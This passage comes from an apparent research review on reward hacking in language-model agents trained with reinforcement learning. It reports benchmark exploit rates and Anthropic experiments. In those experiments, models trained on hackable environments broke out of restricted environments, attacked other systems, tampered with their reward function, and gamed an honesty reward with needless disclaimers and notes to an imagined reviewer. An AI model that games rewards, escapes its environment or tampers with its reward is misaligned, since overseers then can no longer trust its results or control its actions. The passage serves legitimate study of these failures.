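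The exploit rate also rose when agents had to complete several tasks in a row. It was low for one or two tasks, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off. Thaman points out that the fifth task in every series is the first to be graded on hidden data, so agents can't verify their own work. The jump may therefore come more from this change in grading than from the length of the series.

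The benchmark used only five series of each length per model, or 65 across all 13 models. The average exploit rate of 8.1% at a length of five therefore corresponds to about five series, too few to establish the shape of the curve. Some of the smaller percentages are also hard to reconcile with the design. Thaman reports an exploit rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on one family of tasks, but that family had ten instances of six steps each, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. The difference between 0.6% and 13.9% is large enough to be meaningful despite considerable uncertainty of this kind, but the differences among the low-scoring models are too small.

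A stricter environment reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success almost unchanged (83.2% and 82.8%). It gave agents access to fewer files, checked each step and protected the files used for grading. This suggests that better verifiers can reduce exploits by models that have already been trained. Training in the stricter environment would be a harder test, because the policy would have many more attempts to exploit any remaining loopholes.

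### Hackable environments from real training

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers wrote to study hacking, but Anthropic has reported two experiments with environments from its own model training. In one, described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic taught a model about some exploits and then trained it on coding environments where those exploits worked. Anthropic had used the same environments to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

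The study dates the onset of hacking to the point where successful hacks exceed 2% per step, much earlier than SimHack's threshold of one half would. Under the 2% rule, hacking would begin at checkpoint 2 in the invented run with eight checkpoints. In the study, the model's scores on tests for deception and other harmful behaviour rose at about the time hacking began. Because the researchers had taught the model about the exploits, when it began hacking doesn't indicate how long another policy would take to find them.

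Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a second experiment, and the company's summary mentions no such teaching. Anthropic trained a large, Opus-class model on 80 real environments. For each environment, either a model had hacked it in an earlier training run or reviewers had found that one could. The trained model became strongly motivated to achieve high scores. In simulated tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several public Claude models behaved less badly.

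The control makes it likely that the 80 environments caused the change. But Anthropic chose them because they were hackable, so the experiment shows the effect of training on a high concentration of hackable environments. During a month-long review in spring 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its normal mix. That figure includes broken tasks and configuration errors, so the hackable share was presumably smaller.

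Anthropic also describes a case from an ordinary run, the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Staff detected this from odd behaviour rather than from a gap between two scores.

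These cases suggest that a hack learned in one environment may change what an agent does in others. The chat curves can't show this, because Gao and colleagues measured both rewards on the same kind of prompt that they used for training. How far the effect spreads is disputed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that reinforcement learning alone taught a model many ways to hack, with limited transfer beyond coding and essentially no other misaligned behaviour. The two sets of experiments used different models and environments, so it is unclear why their results differ. To catch such effects, a developer needs to measure proxy and gold reward on some tasks outside the training mix.

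### Policy size and sudden shifts

Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap for chat policies of two sizes, but older research on other kinds of agent suggests that agents on long tasks may differ. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed proxies in four environments that didn't involve language models. In one environment, the true reward combined travel time with smooth driving, and a proxy could weight the two incorrectly. True reward dropped in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour as the agents became more capable.

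This sudden change appeared between agents of different capability, each trained on the proxy, so it doesn't show that gold reward collapses abruptly during a single run. A proxy that worked for several small policies may fail for the next larger one, without developers seeing a gradual decline first.

The effect of language model size varies between studies. In Scale AI's medical runs with the weak verifier, exploitation rose by about the same amount in policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. These results can both be right, because the studies measure different abilities. Scale AI's policies all trained against the same lenient verifier, and writing answers that it scored too highly took little skill. SpecBench's agents had to build working software, and a stronger model can narrow the gap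 by making more features work together.

The gridworld agents resemble Scale AI's policies in this respect, since the two larger models ended with similar gaps. These comparisons don't test the fourth feature exactly because, unlike Gao and colleagues' comparisons, none of them compared policies at the same KL distance.

### The five features compared

Gold reward can also peak outside language models. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that in many environments, optimizing an imperfect proxy beyond a critical point lowered performance on the true objective. The table compares this result and the evidence from language models with each feature of the chat pattern.

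| Feature | Evidence for | Evidence against | Long tasks with updated weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward peaks and then falls | Choudhury's agent; the PRIME run; two fine-tuned Countdown-Code models; Karwowski and colleagues | Gold reward rose in the language-agent gridworlds and almost levelled off under Scale AI's panel | Partly: ALFWorld allows 30 actions and the gridworlds 50 moves |
| A formula in KL distance predicts gold reward | No fit from the agent experiments above | KL distance grows with rollout length; Choudhury's agent improved at up to 25 nats | No direct test |
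| A better proxy delays or softens the fall | Choudhury's updated reward models; Scale AI's strong verifier | In the PRIME run and in Lyu and colleagues' runs, hacking moved to another loophole after a repair | Partly: ALFWorld |
| Policy size matters little | Scale AI's three policies; similar gaps in the gridworlds | SpecBench's weaker models had larger gaps; *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found sudden shifts | Partly: the gridworlds |
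| The change is gradual | In CHERRL, a rewarded layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs | In the LeetCode testbed, hacking went from 0.09% to about 79% within 200 steps | No: both used single answers |

The first and third features have the best support, but for both, the evidence closest to long tasks comes from ALFWorld, where a rollout has at most 30 short commands. A coding agent that works for several hours makes far more decisions, and its verifier may have loopholes that a household game doesn't. SpecBench and SWE-Marathon use tasks of that length, but they tested finished agents without training them further.

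Whether the change looks gradual depends partly on which curve researchers look at. A policy may switch quickly to a new exploit on one kind of task while its average gold reward over hundreds of tasks declines slowly. To distinguish sudden switches from gradual decline, researchers would have to plot the hack rate for each loophole alongside the average gold reward in each run.

The table can't show whether qualities that only an expert would notice, such as how easy code is to maintain, also improve at first and then get worse as training continues. The training runs in it use exact checks, fuller test suites or language models as the gold standard, and the maintainers in METR's study reviewed code only from finished models.
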